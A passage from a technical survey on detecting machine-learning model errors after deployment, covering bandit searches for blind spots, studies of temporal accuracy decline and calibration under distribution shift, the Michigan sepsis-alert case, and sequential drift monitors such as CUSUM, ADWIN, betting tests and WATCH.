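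The 2017 bandit handles only rested change, where a partition changes only when it is searched, because it discounts old results by how much a partition has shrunk. If a partition holds 80 cases and 40 new ones arrive while the searcher removes 40, the ratio of current to earlier cases is 80/80, so old results keep their full weight. If the partition grows to 160 cases, the ratio is 2, so an old result counts twice as much as a new one.

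With steady refilling all the weights tend to 1, and the algorithm picks the partition with the highest value of

(average utility in the partition) + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of past queries in that partition and t is the number in all partitions together. This is UCB, the standard bandit method for machines whose payouts never change. Lakkaraju and colleagues reject UCB as unsuitable for their problem, and it did worse than their own bandit in their tests. A discount based on age can collapse in the same way: Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, point out that discounted UCB turns into ordinary UCB when the discount factor is 1.

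UCB would be a good choice if the new cases had the same error rate as the old ones. The trouble starts when a partition that used to be safe goes bad. The following calculation of the cost is original and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose that 500 queries in partition A have found no errors, perhaps during an audit before launch, and that partition B yields 0.3 per query. A's average is zero, so its score consists only of the bonus. B's score is about 0.3, because after very many queries its own bonus is close to zero. The algorithm returns to A only when

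√(2 ln t / 500) > 0.3, which means ln t > 0.3² × 500 / 2 = 22.5.

The total number of queries therefore has to reach about e^22.5, or 5.9 billion. At 1,000 queries a day, this takes about 16,000 years, during which the model could be wrong about every case in A without affecting the search.

The calculation assumes two partitions, weights of exactly 1 and a constant yield in B. A fixed cost per query would not change the result, because it lowers both averages equally. The 500 fruitless queries do matter a great deal, and UCB would not have made that many so early on its own. If B had yielded 0.3 from the beginning, UCB would have spent only about 205 of its first 10,000 queries on A. It would then return to A each time the total grew by 4.6%, which means about once every 460 queries at that stage and once every 4,600 after 100,000 queries. Without the audit, the wait is much shorter, but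 it still grows in proportion to the number of queries already made.

Garivier and Moulines prove more generally that if a policy seldom plays some machine, there is always a time at which that machine could improve and the policy would not detect it for a long while. For UCB, the resulting regret, which is the shortfall from always playing whichever machine is best at the moment, is at least of the order of T / log T over T plays.

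They also ran a simulation with three machines and 10,000 plays. The first machine paid out half the time. The third paid out 40% of the time, except between plays 3,000 and 5,000, when it paid out 90%. UCB switched to the third machine quickly, because it had played that machine so little that the bonus was still large. After play 5,000, it took a very long time to go back to the first. Two variants, one that discounts old results by age and one that uses only the results in a recent window, adapted to the changes much faster.

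The obvious repair is to make the search forget in one of these ways, and it does help, but it has a cost. Mendelson and Tadmor show that, for every window length, there is a problem with at most one change on which the windowed version has a regret of at least

(1/20) × min{T, (K ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)}.

Another known policy limits its regret to the order of √(KT ln(KT)) on all such problems, which grows more slowly with T. A short window discards results that the algorithm needs to tell similar machines apart, while a long one keeps results from before the change. The coverage search does not discount old results, because Bansal and Weld estimate a cluster's error rate from all the queries made in it, weighted equally.

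The problem would be easier if error rates could only fall. For that case, Seznec and colleagues have an algorithm that needs neither a window length nor a discount factor. It computes an upper limit on a machine's payout from the last result, from the last two, from the last three and so on, and uses the lowest of these limits. This works because an upper limit on a past payout still holds if payouts never rise. If they can rise, the limit applies only to past payouts, and the algorithm also needs some way to detect changes, to drop or discount old results, or to try neglected machines at random.

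Even falling payouts are a problem when some machines are rested and others restless. Seznec and colleagues prove that every strategy then has a regret of at least about T/8 on some two-machine problem. The restless machine's payout may be available only now, while the rested machine's payout will still be there later, so the right choice depends on future payouts that the player cannot know. A searcher has the same difficulty when choosing between a fraud wave that may end next week and a backlog of old cases that will still be there.

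### Rerunning the search every month

The strongest reply to all this is that an operator can repeat the search every month with a fresh collection, new partitions and a bandit that starts with no history. This solves much of the problem. New kinds of input can enter the collection, the partitions fit the current data and model, and 500 old fruitless queries no longer count against a region. Repeated sampling is also more likely to include rare kinds that persist. If a kind makes up 0.1% of the stream, one sample of 2,000 has a 13.5% chance of containing none of it, while three monthly samples together have a 0.25% chance. If labels are cheap and the stream changes slowly, a monthly search may well be enough.

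It still leaves a delay of up to a month, plus the time it takes to get labels. The lender in the earlier example receives 10,000 applications a month, and 40 of them start to come from a new kind of borrower. If these borrowers first appear three days before the end of the month, only about four of them will be among that month's applications, and a random sample of 2,000 has a 41% chance of missing all four. If it does, the next sample comes a month later, and by then the model will have been confidently wrong about more than 30 of these borrowers.

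Searching every week shortens the wait, but with the same yearly budget, each sample can be only a quarter as large. If a kind of input makes up 0.1% of the data, a weekly sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it. Over four weeks, the chance of missing it is still 13.5%, so the only gain is that some errors turn up earlier.

The operator also needs new labels for every run. On a dataset of coding-agent sessions, Li and colleagues' procedure needed 3,045 true labels on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, a loose target. Repeating this from scratch every month would take about 36,500 labels a year. An automatic labeller reduced the number of true labels to 896 per run, but the procedure then had to examine 8,943 sessions. A developer who keeps a list of the failures found so far should need fewer labels in later runs, because only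 new kinds of failure would count. If each run ends in a statistical test, the chance of at least one false alarm rises with the number of runs.

Finally, nothing connects one month's findings with the next. Each run partitions the data separately, so April's search might report errors on "pale dogs on grass" and May's on "white dogs outdoors". These could be one blind spot or two, and if the developers retrained the model in between, they can't tell whether the repair failed or a new problem appeared. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026) proposes breaking each observed error down into basic conditions, such as "driving in low visibility", and recording it in a shared "test space" made up of those conditions. Two errors with the same conditions would then count as related regardless of when they occurred. The proposal leaves open how to build such a space and how to match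 errors to it. The list of conditions may also omit some that become important later.

### What fixed sets are still good for

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a test score can stand for a model's error on new cases if three conditions hold: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. A changing stream breaks the single-distribution condition. The evaluation of predictive models still largely rests on that condition, according to *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025).

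Models' rankings hold up better than their scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe what happened when researchers followed the original procedure to build a new version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos for testing image classifiers. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photos, but their order stayed the same. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives the detailed results. On one version of the new test set, none of the 13 leading models moved by more than one place. So a fixed test set can help a lender choose between two models even if it gives a poor estimate of how many mistakes either will make next year.

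Model rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, as *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that changing the mix of questions in a language-model test moved a model's accuracy over an average range of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and significantly shifted the models' ranks in more than half of the comparisons. Covariate shift also changes the mix of inputs, so when two models are close, a ranking from an old test set needs checking against recent cases.

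Fixed sets also suit regression tests, in which developers run an updated model on cases that earlier versions got wrong. The inputs are the same each time, so a new mistake must come from the update. The stored labels need occasional review, because after concept shift a model could fail the test for giving an answer that has since become correct.

Before a model is released, there is no stream to monitor, so a fixed dataset is usually the best evidence available. A developer can use Li and colleagues' bound to decide when to stop testing, and Pal and colleagues' measure to decide where to collect more data first. The measure can also weight each state by how much an error there would matter. In an example with a wearable sensor, Pal and colleagues required 150 recordings per activity and gave falls five times the weight of walking. Walking had 307 recordings and added nothing to the measure's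 total. Forward and backward falls had 122 each and added the most, so the developer should collect more recordings of these falls before the device goes on sale.

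## How errors and confidence change after deployment

Several studies have measured how models perform on data newer than their training data, and nearly all of them report average error. Fewer studies have tested whether confidence scores stay reliable when the inputs change, which matters more for unknown unknowns.

### Error and model age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated deployments on 32 datasets. The models had to predict the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, examination delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports, and the next day's closing price of 11 stocks. The researchers used four model types: ridge regression (a linear model), random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. In each of 20,000 simulations, they picked a random deployment date t₀, trained a model on the year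 before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They then computed

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A ratio of 2 means that the error has doubled since deployment.

Vela and colleagues report that performance degraded in 91% of the 128 pairs of dataset and model type. They had kept only pairs that performed well at first and datasets in which the quantity being predicted did not change abruptly, so an operator would have had little warning. Degradation also depended on the model. On the same weather data, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate.

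The 91% figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define how far the ratio had to rise for a pair to count as degraded. Its examples of gradual degradation include two models whose error the researchers say stayed virtually unchanged for several years. The datasets also overlap in subject (11 of the 32 are stocks), so they amount to fewer than 32 independent tests. All the models predict a quantity without a confidence score, so the study contains no information about unknown unknowns.

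Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, turned to classifiers. They trained on the earlier years of five datasets and tested on the later ones. These are their results for standard training:

| Task | Score on past data (%) | Score on future data (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
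| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Subject of a scientific paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

The scores are accuracies, except for predictions of deaths in hospital, which are scored by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Yao and colleagues tried 12 other training methods, several of them designed for changing data, but none was consistently better.

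The researchers put the average drop at 20%, but the drops in their table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores. Neither figure estimates the drop for models in general, because the benchmark includes only datasets that showed a substantial drop. The researchers left out a precipitation dataset on which a model trained on earlier months scored 46.1%, compared with 47.6% for one whose training data included the test months. The decline also wasn't always steady. Models trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 did better on photos from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

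Newer work mostly finds declines as well. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained models on all data up to each of a series of dates and tested each model on every later period. On yearbook photos, accuracy was 7.1 to 13.9 percentage points lower on later years than on the period where the training data ended. Convolutional networks lost the most, falling from about 93% to 79%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the most accurate model at training time is often the least robust. These networks did decline the fastest, but at 79% they were still far more accurate than the slowest-declining model, a small network that fell from about 69% to 62%. The initially most accurate models lost their advantage only on the most distant years.

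On scientific papers, most models lost only about three points of AUC. This may understate the decline, because all the text models used word representations from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. A classifier "trained up to 2010" therefore had indirect access to later text. *Impermanent* (2026), a live benchmark for forecasting, avoids such leaks by collecting each forecast before the true value exists.

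*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that language models trained on one year's text do worse the further the test year is from the training year, and that performance drops more when the test text is newer than the training text. However, in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026), several models trained on 1850–2014 had a lower temperature error on 2015–2023 than on the historical test data, possibly because the later period was easier to predict.

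### Outdated models and harder data

The climate result points to a problem with all these comparisons. If later data can be easier, they can also be harder, and then even a freshly trained model would do worse. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, suggest that this happened with the yearbook photos, where the two classes overlap more from decade to decade. They propose dividing the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the target period:

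g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

where A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 72%. If a new model would score 80%, the ratio is 0.9, and only 8 of the 18 lost points come from the model's age. On satellite images, a model that Iovine and colleagues had updated up to a given year kept at least 60% of the new model's accuracy for 5.1 years on average. That is a lenient standard.

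In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) applied the same idea to 1,010 prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would receive a certain diagnosis within three months. For each task, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on the current year. The newer model was clearly better in 98 tasks (9.7%), and 62 of those were in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

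A test that looked only for a fall in the old model's score flagged 72 tasks, 37 of which were among the 98. For example, it missed colonoscopy prediction in 2020. The 2019 model did better on that task in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better still.

Ji and colleagues also searched for subgroups in which the old model had fallen behind and found at least one in 93.0% of the tasks. They checked each subgroup on patients they had not used to find it, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the search could use the outcome itself to define a subgroup, as in "patients aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer". This makes subgroups easier to find, but when the model makes its prediction, nobody can tell who belongs to such a group. The result shows that a good average can hide local failures, but 93.0% is not the share of models with a blind spot that an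 operator could have found in time.

### Confidence after a shift

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins B_s by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_s (|B_s| / N) × |accuracy(B_s) − average confidence(B_s)|.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, carried out the best-known test of what a shift does to it. They distorted photos in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used. The table gives the ECE across all the distorted versions of two photo collections:

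| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. The developer chooses T on validation data, so it corrects for the overconfidence found there but doesn't adjust to later changes. On advertising data in which Ovadia and colleagues had randomly replaced some of the input values, the median ECE was higher with temperature scaling (0.113) than without it (0.097). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure with current models for satellite images. Under heavy simulated cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403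 after.

Other recent results are more encouraging. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new scanner or a different region. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles were better calibrated than single models, on both shifted and unshifted data. Adding some unrelated images (photos of textures) to the calibration data also improved a single model's calibration after the shift, although it sometimes made calibration on unshifted data considerably worse.

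*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compares two generations of image models. The older models were already overconfident and became extremely so under severe shifts. The newer models tended to be underconfident on familiar data, so such shifts brought them closer to calibration or made them slightly overconfident. An operator therefore can't assume that a shift will make a particular model badly overconfident, but the satellite results are a reason not to assume that it won't.

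### The same loss of accuracy with different errors

A well-calibrated model gives most hard cases low confidence scores, so its errors on them are known unknowns. After the data shifts, the model may give new hard cases high scores, and its errors on those would be unknown unknowns. The score of an existing known unknown doesn't rise over time, because a fixed model always gives the same input the same score.

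Consider a hypothetical lender whose model gets 500 of 10,000 applications wrong. The confidence threshold is 0.8, and staff review every application below it. Then the applicants change and the number of errors rises to 700. The table shows two ways in which this could happen:

| | Cases below 0.8 | Errors among them | Cases above 0.8 | Errors among them | Errors that staff can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
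| Before the change | 1,000 | 340 | 9,000 | 160 | 68% |
| Confidence falls too | 1,600 | 544 | 8,400 | 156 | 78% |
| Confidence stays the same | 1,000 | 340 | 9,000 | 360 | 49% |

Accuracy drops from 95% to 93% in both cases. If confidence falls too, the lender has 600 more applications to review but no more unknown unknowns than before. If confidence stays the same, the unknown unknowns more than double, and the lender can't detect the increase from the review workload.

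The studies of model age cannot distinguish these two cases. Vela and colleagues had no confidence scores to measure, and Yao and colleagues, Holzinger and Colletti, and Iovine and colleagues compared models by accuracy and similar overall scores. Calibration studies are more informative, but the ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence and includes errors at every level of confidence, so a model could have a high ECE but few confident errors.

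The most direct count of unknown unknowns comes from a genetics test by Ovadia and colleagues, who trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions with at least 0.9 confidence were right, so more than a third were unknown unknowns. That share depends on how many sequences from unfamiliar classes the researchers added, since a classifier that knows only ten classes must get all the others wrong. This was also a single test with novel classes, and none of these studies counted a deployed classifier's confident errors as they appeared.

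### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely adopted system that alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the model's alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. As Ji and colleagues summarise it, the pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model had started to give spurious alerts.

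That explanation is plausible, but the nurses' reports don't prove it. They show there were more alerts than staff could handle, which can happen even if the alerts are correct. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* raises this possibility and notes that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed transfer to intensive care or died. Some of the extra alerts may well have been for patients in real danger.

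A false alert is not necessarily an unknown unknown either. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports results for a different sepsis model, which was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and raised alerts at a predicted risk of 10% or more. In 2017–2019, the model missed one more case among every 11 patients with sepsis, and raised seven more false alarms among every 89 without it, than it had in 2008–2010.

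A patient with an estimated risk of 12% would set off a false alarm, even though sepsis is unlikely at that risk. The missed patient had an estimated risk of 10% or less, so the model was at least 90% confident that there was no sepsis. With a confidence threshold just below 0.9, the missed patient is a new unknown unknown, but the false alarm at 12% is not. Nurses have to respond to false alarms and will complain if there are too many, but a missed patient sets off no alarm.

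## Detecting a rise in error when labels arrive

The nurses in Michigan noticed a problem because they had to respond to every alert. An operator who receives true labels can instead check for rising error directly, by recording a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one. Most of the methods below monitor that sequence. Their designers often assume that each label arrives before the next prediction. The methods still work when labels arrive months later, but the alarms are delayed as well.

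### Adding up excess errors

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") dates from 1954 and keeps a running total of the errors beyond the usual rate. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, write the update as

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − p₀ − k),

where e_t is 1 if prediction t is wrong and 0 if it is right, p₀ is the model's normal error rate, and k is a small allowance for harmless increases. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. At the normal error rate, the total tends to fall by k per case until it reaches zero. If the error rate jumps by Δ, the total rises by Δ − k per case on average, so

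delay ≈ h / (Δ − k).

Suppose a lender's model is normally wrong on 5% of applications, and k is 0.01. Each error then adds 0.94 to the total, and each correct prediction subtracts 0.06. If the error rate jumps to 15% and the threshold is 10, the alarm comes after about 10 / 0.09 = 111 cases. A threshold of 20 doubles the delay to about 222 cases, but the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 10 gives one false alarm about every 12,000 cases, and a threshold of 20 gives one about every 550,000. A lender with 10,000 applications a month would therefore get a false alarm about every five weeks with a threshold of 10, and every four or five years with a threshold of 20.

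CUSUM is much worse at detecting small increases. In the earlier example of 40 unfamiliar borrowers, the error rate rose only from 5% to 5.28%. That increase is smaller than k, so the total still tends to fall. A smaller k would help, but ordinary variation would then push the total up more often. The lender would need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

The Page-Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM. The version in River, a Python library for data streams, uses the average error rate so far in place of a fixed p₀, so the operator doesn't need to know the normal error rate in advance. But if errors increase slowly, the baseline rises with them.

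The false-alarm figures above depend on knowing that 5% of predictions are normally wrong. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams Leveraging Unsupervised Model Errors*, derive a threshold that assumes much less about the distribution of the errors. To guarantee an average of at least A cases between false alarms, they set

h = B² ln(A) / (8k),

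where B is the width of the range in which each step must lie. For the lender, B is 1, and A = 12,000 gives a threshold of about 117. The delay after a jump to 15% would then be about 1,300 cases instead of 111. The guarantee still requires the errors to be independent of one another while nothing has changed.

### Comparing two windows

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN ("adaptive windowing"), which needs no baseline error rate. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and, as new ones arrive, splits the window into an older and a newer part at many points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN reports a change and drops old results from the window.

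For example, the window might hold 1,000 results, with 40 errors among the oldest 800 (5%) and 30 among the newest 200 (15%). The sizes of the two parts determine whether this ten-point difference is enough to signal a change, because small samples vary more by chance. While the data are stable, the window grows, which lets ADWIN detect smaller changes. After a change, the window shrinks, so the older results no longer affect the average.

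Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on ADWIN's rates of false alarms and missed changes. ADWIN needs on the order of 1/Δ² cases to detect a jump of size Δ, according to Minato and colleagues, whereas CUSUM's delay is on the order of 1/Δ. Halving the jump roughly quadruples the number of cases ADWIN needs but, if k is small, only doubles CUSUM's delay.

### Why a daily test raises false alarms

An operator could instead run a statistical test every morning to check whether the error rate is higher than it was before deployment. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. With a new sample every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

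Testing all the data collected so far makes the chance of a false alarm grow more slowly, because the daily tests share data, but the chance still approaches 100% if the testing never stops. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with sequences of ones and zeros whose true average was 0.6. They repeatedly calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound, meant to exceed the true average only 10% of the time. The bound worked as intended at any single sample size, but the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

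One remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm probability α among the tests. The i-th test can use the level 6α / (π²i²), because these levels add up to α over infinitely many tests. With α at 5%, the 30th daily test would have to be significant at about the 0.003% level. This controls false alarms but makes real increases harder to detect, because it does not account for the overlap in data between successive tests.

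A sequential test avoids this waste by controlling the chance of ever raising a false alarm:

P(an alarm at any time, if the error has not risen too far) ≤ α.

The operator can look at the result after every case, and stop or continue at will, without increasing that chance.

### Comparing current error with error before deployment

Podkopaev and Ramdas built such a test for harmful shifts, which they define as those that raise the model's risk by more than a chosen tolerance. It has three steps:

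1. Before deployment, use labelled validation data to calculate an upper confidence bound U on the model's original risk.
2. As new labels arrive, keep updating a lower confidence bound L_t on its current risk. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + tolerance.

If the true increase is within the tolerance, the test can raise an alarm only when at least one of the two bounds is wrong. If each bound is wrong with probability at most α/2, the chance of a false alarm is at most α. The test works for any bounded loss, however the input distribution changes.

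The margins in the two bounds limit what the test can detect. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 validation cases put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. A rise of 6 points would count as harmful, but the test would usually never detect it, however many new cases arrived. A larger validation set would reduce that margin.

If the data keep changing, "current risk" in this test means the average since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. If a model has a 5% error rate for 10,000 cases and a 15% error rate after that, the average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm when any of these tests does. This version responds faster to late changes, but it limits only how often false alarms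 occur on average, not the chance of ever raising one. The number of calculations also grows with the square of the number of cases.

The researchers tried the main test on distorted images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently led to an alarm, although a person would probably find those images the easiest to read. In a second experiment, a model gave each photo a set of possible labels that was supposed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest was consistently harmful. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the images looked different would also have raised one for the harmless distortions.

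The test can use labels that arrive late or cover only some of the cases, but the labelled cases have to be representative. A lender's earliest labels are not representative, because they are all defaults.

### Betting that the model has exceeded an error limit

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether a model's risk has gone above a fixed limit r at any moment, instead of testing its average since monitoring began. Their test works like a series of bets against the claim that the risk is within the limit. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and after t cases has

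M_t = (1 + b₁(z₁ − r)) × … × (1 + b_t(z_t − r)).

Here z_i is the loss on case i (in the simplest version, 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction), and b_i is the stake. The stake can depend only on earlier results and must be less than 1/r so that the gambler can never go into debt. If the risk stays within the limit, none of these bets is favourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The test therefore raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/α.

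Suppose the limit is 10%, α is 10% and the stake is always 2. A correct prediction multiplies the money by 0.8 and an error multiplies it by 2.8. If exactly 10% of predictions are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. If 30% are wrong from the start, the money typically takes about 15 cases to reach 10 units, which is enough for an alarm.

A fixed stake delays the alarm if the model starts well. After 100 cases with a 5% error rate, the gambler would typically have about a ten-millionth of a unit left. If the error rate then rose to 30%, the alarm would take about 120 cases instead of 15. Timans and colleagues therefore calculate each stake from past results. The stake is zero while the observed error rate is below the limit, and rises when the evidence of a violation is strong. A long good record still causes some delay because it keeps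 the observed error rate low, but the operator can reduce that delay by calculating the stake from recent cases only.

The researchers compared the betting test with three other monitors. The simplest raises an alarm when the recent average loss passes the limit. The other two are also betting tests, but one uses a formula similar to one behind Podkopaev and Ramdas's confidence bounds, and the other adds up the gambler's wins and losses instead of multiplying them. The tasks were to spot photos of house numbers among photos of animals and vehicles, to give a set of possible land uses for a satellite image, and to give a range for the condition of a ship's gas turbine. In each task, the researchers monitored many possible settings of the model at once, all with a limit of 10%. These are the average delays when cases arrived one at a time, counted from the point where an estimate of the true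 risk passed the limit:

| Task | Recent average | Settings with more than 10% false alarms | Betting test | Alternative betting formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar photos | 77 | 71% | 349 | 833 |
| Satellite images | 137 | 3% | 239 | 329 |
| Ship turbine | 146 | 9% | 394 | 1,077 |

The third column refers to the recent average. The additive test, which the table leaves out, had delays between those of the other two betting tests. None of the three betting tests raised a false alarm in these experiments. The recent average has much shorter delays, but these include premature alarms, which count as negative delays and lower the mean. When every photo became unfamiliar early on, the betting test was slightly faster than the recent average, with a delay of 90 cases compared with 104.

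The false-alarm guarantee applies to each setting separately. If an operator monitored 100 safe settings with α at 10%, an average of up to ten could raise false alarms. The guarantee also doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting looks safest. The test produced no false alarms, although α allowed them in 10% of runs, so it is probably more conservative than necessary, which adds to the delay.

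### Adapting to mild shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets to distinguish between kinds of shift. It builds on conformal test martingales. For each new case, these compute a number p, the share of a set of older labelled cases on which the model's error was larger than on the new one (ties are broken at random). If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A run of low values means the new errors are unusually large. The test bets that the values are not evenly spread and raises an alarm once its winnings are large enough.

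A harmless shift can also make the spread of p uneven. If more applicants come from a group that is easy to predict, p will tend to be high, and a standard test may raise an alarm even though the model is doing better than before. Podkopaev and Ramdas found a related problem in simulations, where these tests responded much the same way to slow benign drift and slow harmful drift.

WATCH corrects for mild covariate shift by giving each older case a weight that reflects how common such inputs have become:

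weight(x) ≈ (frequency of x now) / (frequency of x before).

If applicants under 25 used to make up 10% of the stream and now make up 20%, each older case from that group gets a weight of 2, and each of the others gets about 0.89. In practice, WATCH estimates the weights with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. If the weights are accurate and the correct answers have not changed, p is evenly spread again and the test's winnings are not expected to grow. If the new inputs are unlike any of the older cases, no weighting will help, and the test should raise an alarm.

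A second test runs alongside the main one and uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts to adjust the weights. The two tests together also suggest a diagnosis:

| Input test | Main test | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No alarm | No shift detected |
| Change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which WATCH has adapted to |
| Change | Alarm | Inputs too far outside the earlier range |
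| No change | Alarm | Concept shift |

This works best when only one thing changes. If a recession brings in new kinds of borrowers and also makes familiar ones more likely to default, both tests may detect a change, and someone using the table would attribute the rise in error to the inputs alone. The diagnosis of concept shift also depends on the input test, which might have missed a real change.

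In an experiment with US medical-spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a benign covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 cases. The standard test raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH did not. WATCH's weights also narrowed the range the model gave for each prediction, and the ranges still contained the true value about as often as intended. In another experiment, they brightened photos. At the mildest level, with more than half of the photos unaltered, only the standard test raised an alarm. At the strongest level, with 30% unaltered, both tests did.

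The researchers also measured how quickly WATCH detected concept shifts, in comparison with Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods. The first two columns of delays below are for tests that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The last two are for versions that restart after alarms and limit only the average frequency of false alarms:

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, restarting | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarting |
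|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times as fast in the first comparison, but most of that advantage disappears in the second. A likely reason is that the restarting versions don't have to offset the good results from before the shift. An alarm from Podkopaev and Ramdas's test also shows that risk has risen by more than a stated amount, while an alarm from WATCH shows only that the errors no longer follow the expected pattern.

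The first four versions of the paper also left out a condition that the false-alarm guarantee needs. Each new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added the condition after finding a counterexample with three observations. The covariate-shift test described here satisfies it, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

### When the model updates itself

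All these methods are simplest to use with a model that stays the same after deployment, but many models for data streams learn from each new label. Minato and colleagues show that such a model can correct its errors so quickly that a separate monitor never collects enough evidence to raise an alarm.

The experiments used the Adaptive Random Forest, which classifies cases by a vote among several decision trees (ten here). Each tree adjusts its leaves, the end points where it assigns labels, as new labels arrive. Each tree also has its own ADWIN detector. When that detector gives a warning, the forest starts training a replacement tree, which it swaps in if the detector confirms the change.

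The researchers then added a CUSUM monitor with a threshold of 50 and a k of 0.01. After a jump of 0.33 in the error rate, the monitor would need about 50 / 0.32 = 156 cases at the higher rate to raise an alarm. The forest recovered too soon for that:

| What the forest could do | Shifts detected |
|---|---|
| Adjust leaves and replace trees freely | 0 of 100 |
| Adjust leaves and replace one tree | 18 of 100 |
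| Adjust leaves only | 49 of 100 |

Adjusting the leaves accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors, and the first replacement for only 0.71%. The first replacement still lowered detection from 49 to 18, presumably because the CUSUM total was close to the threshold in many runs.

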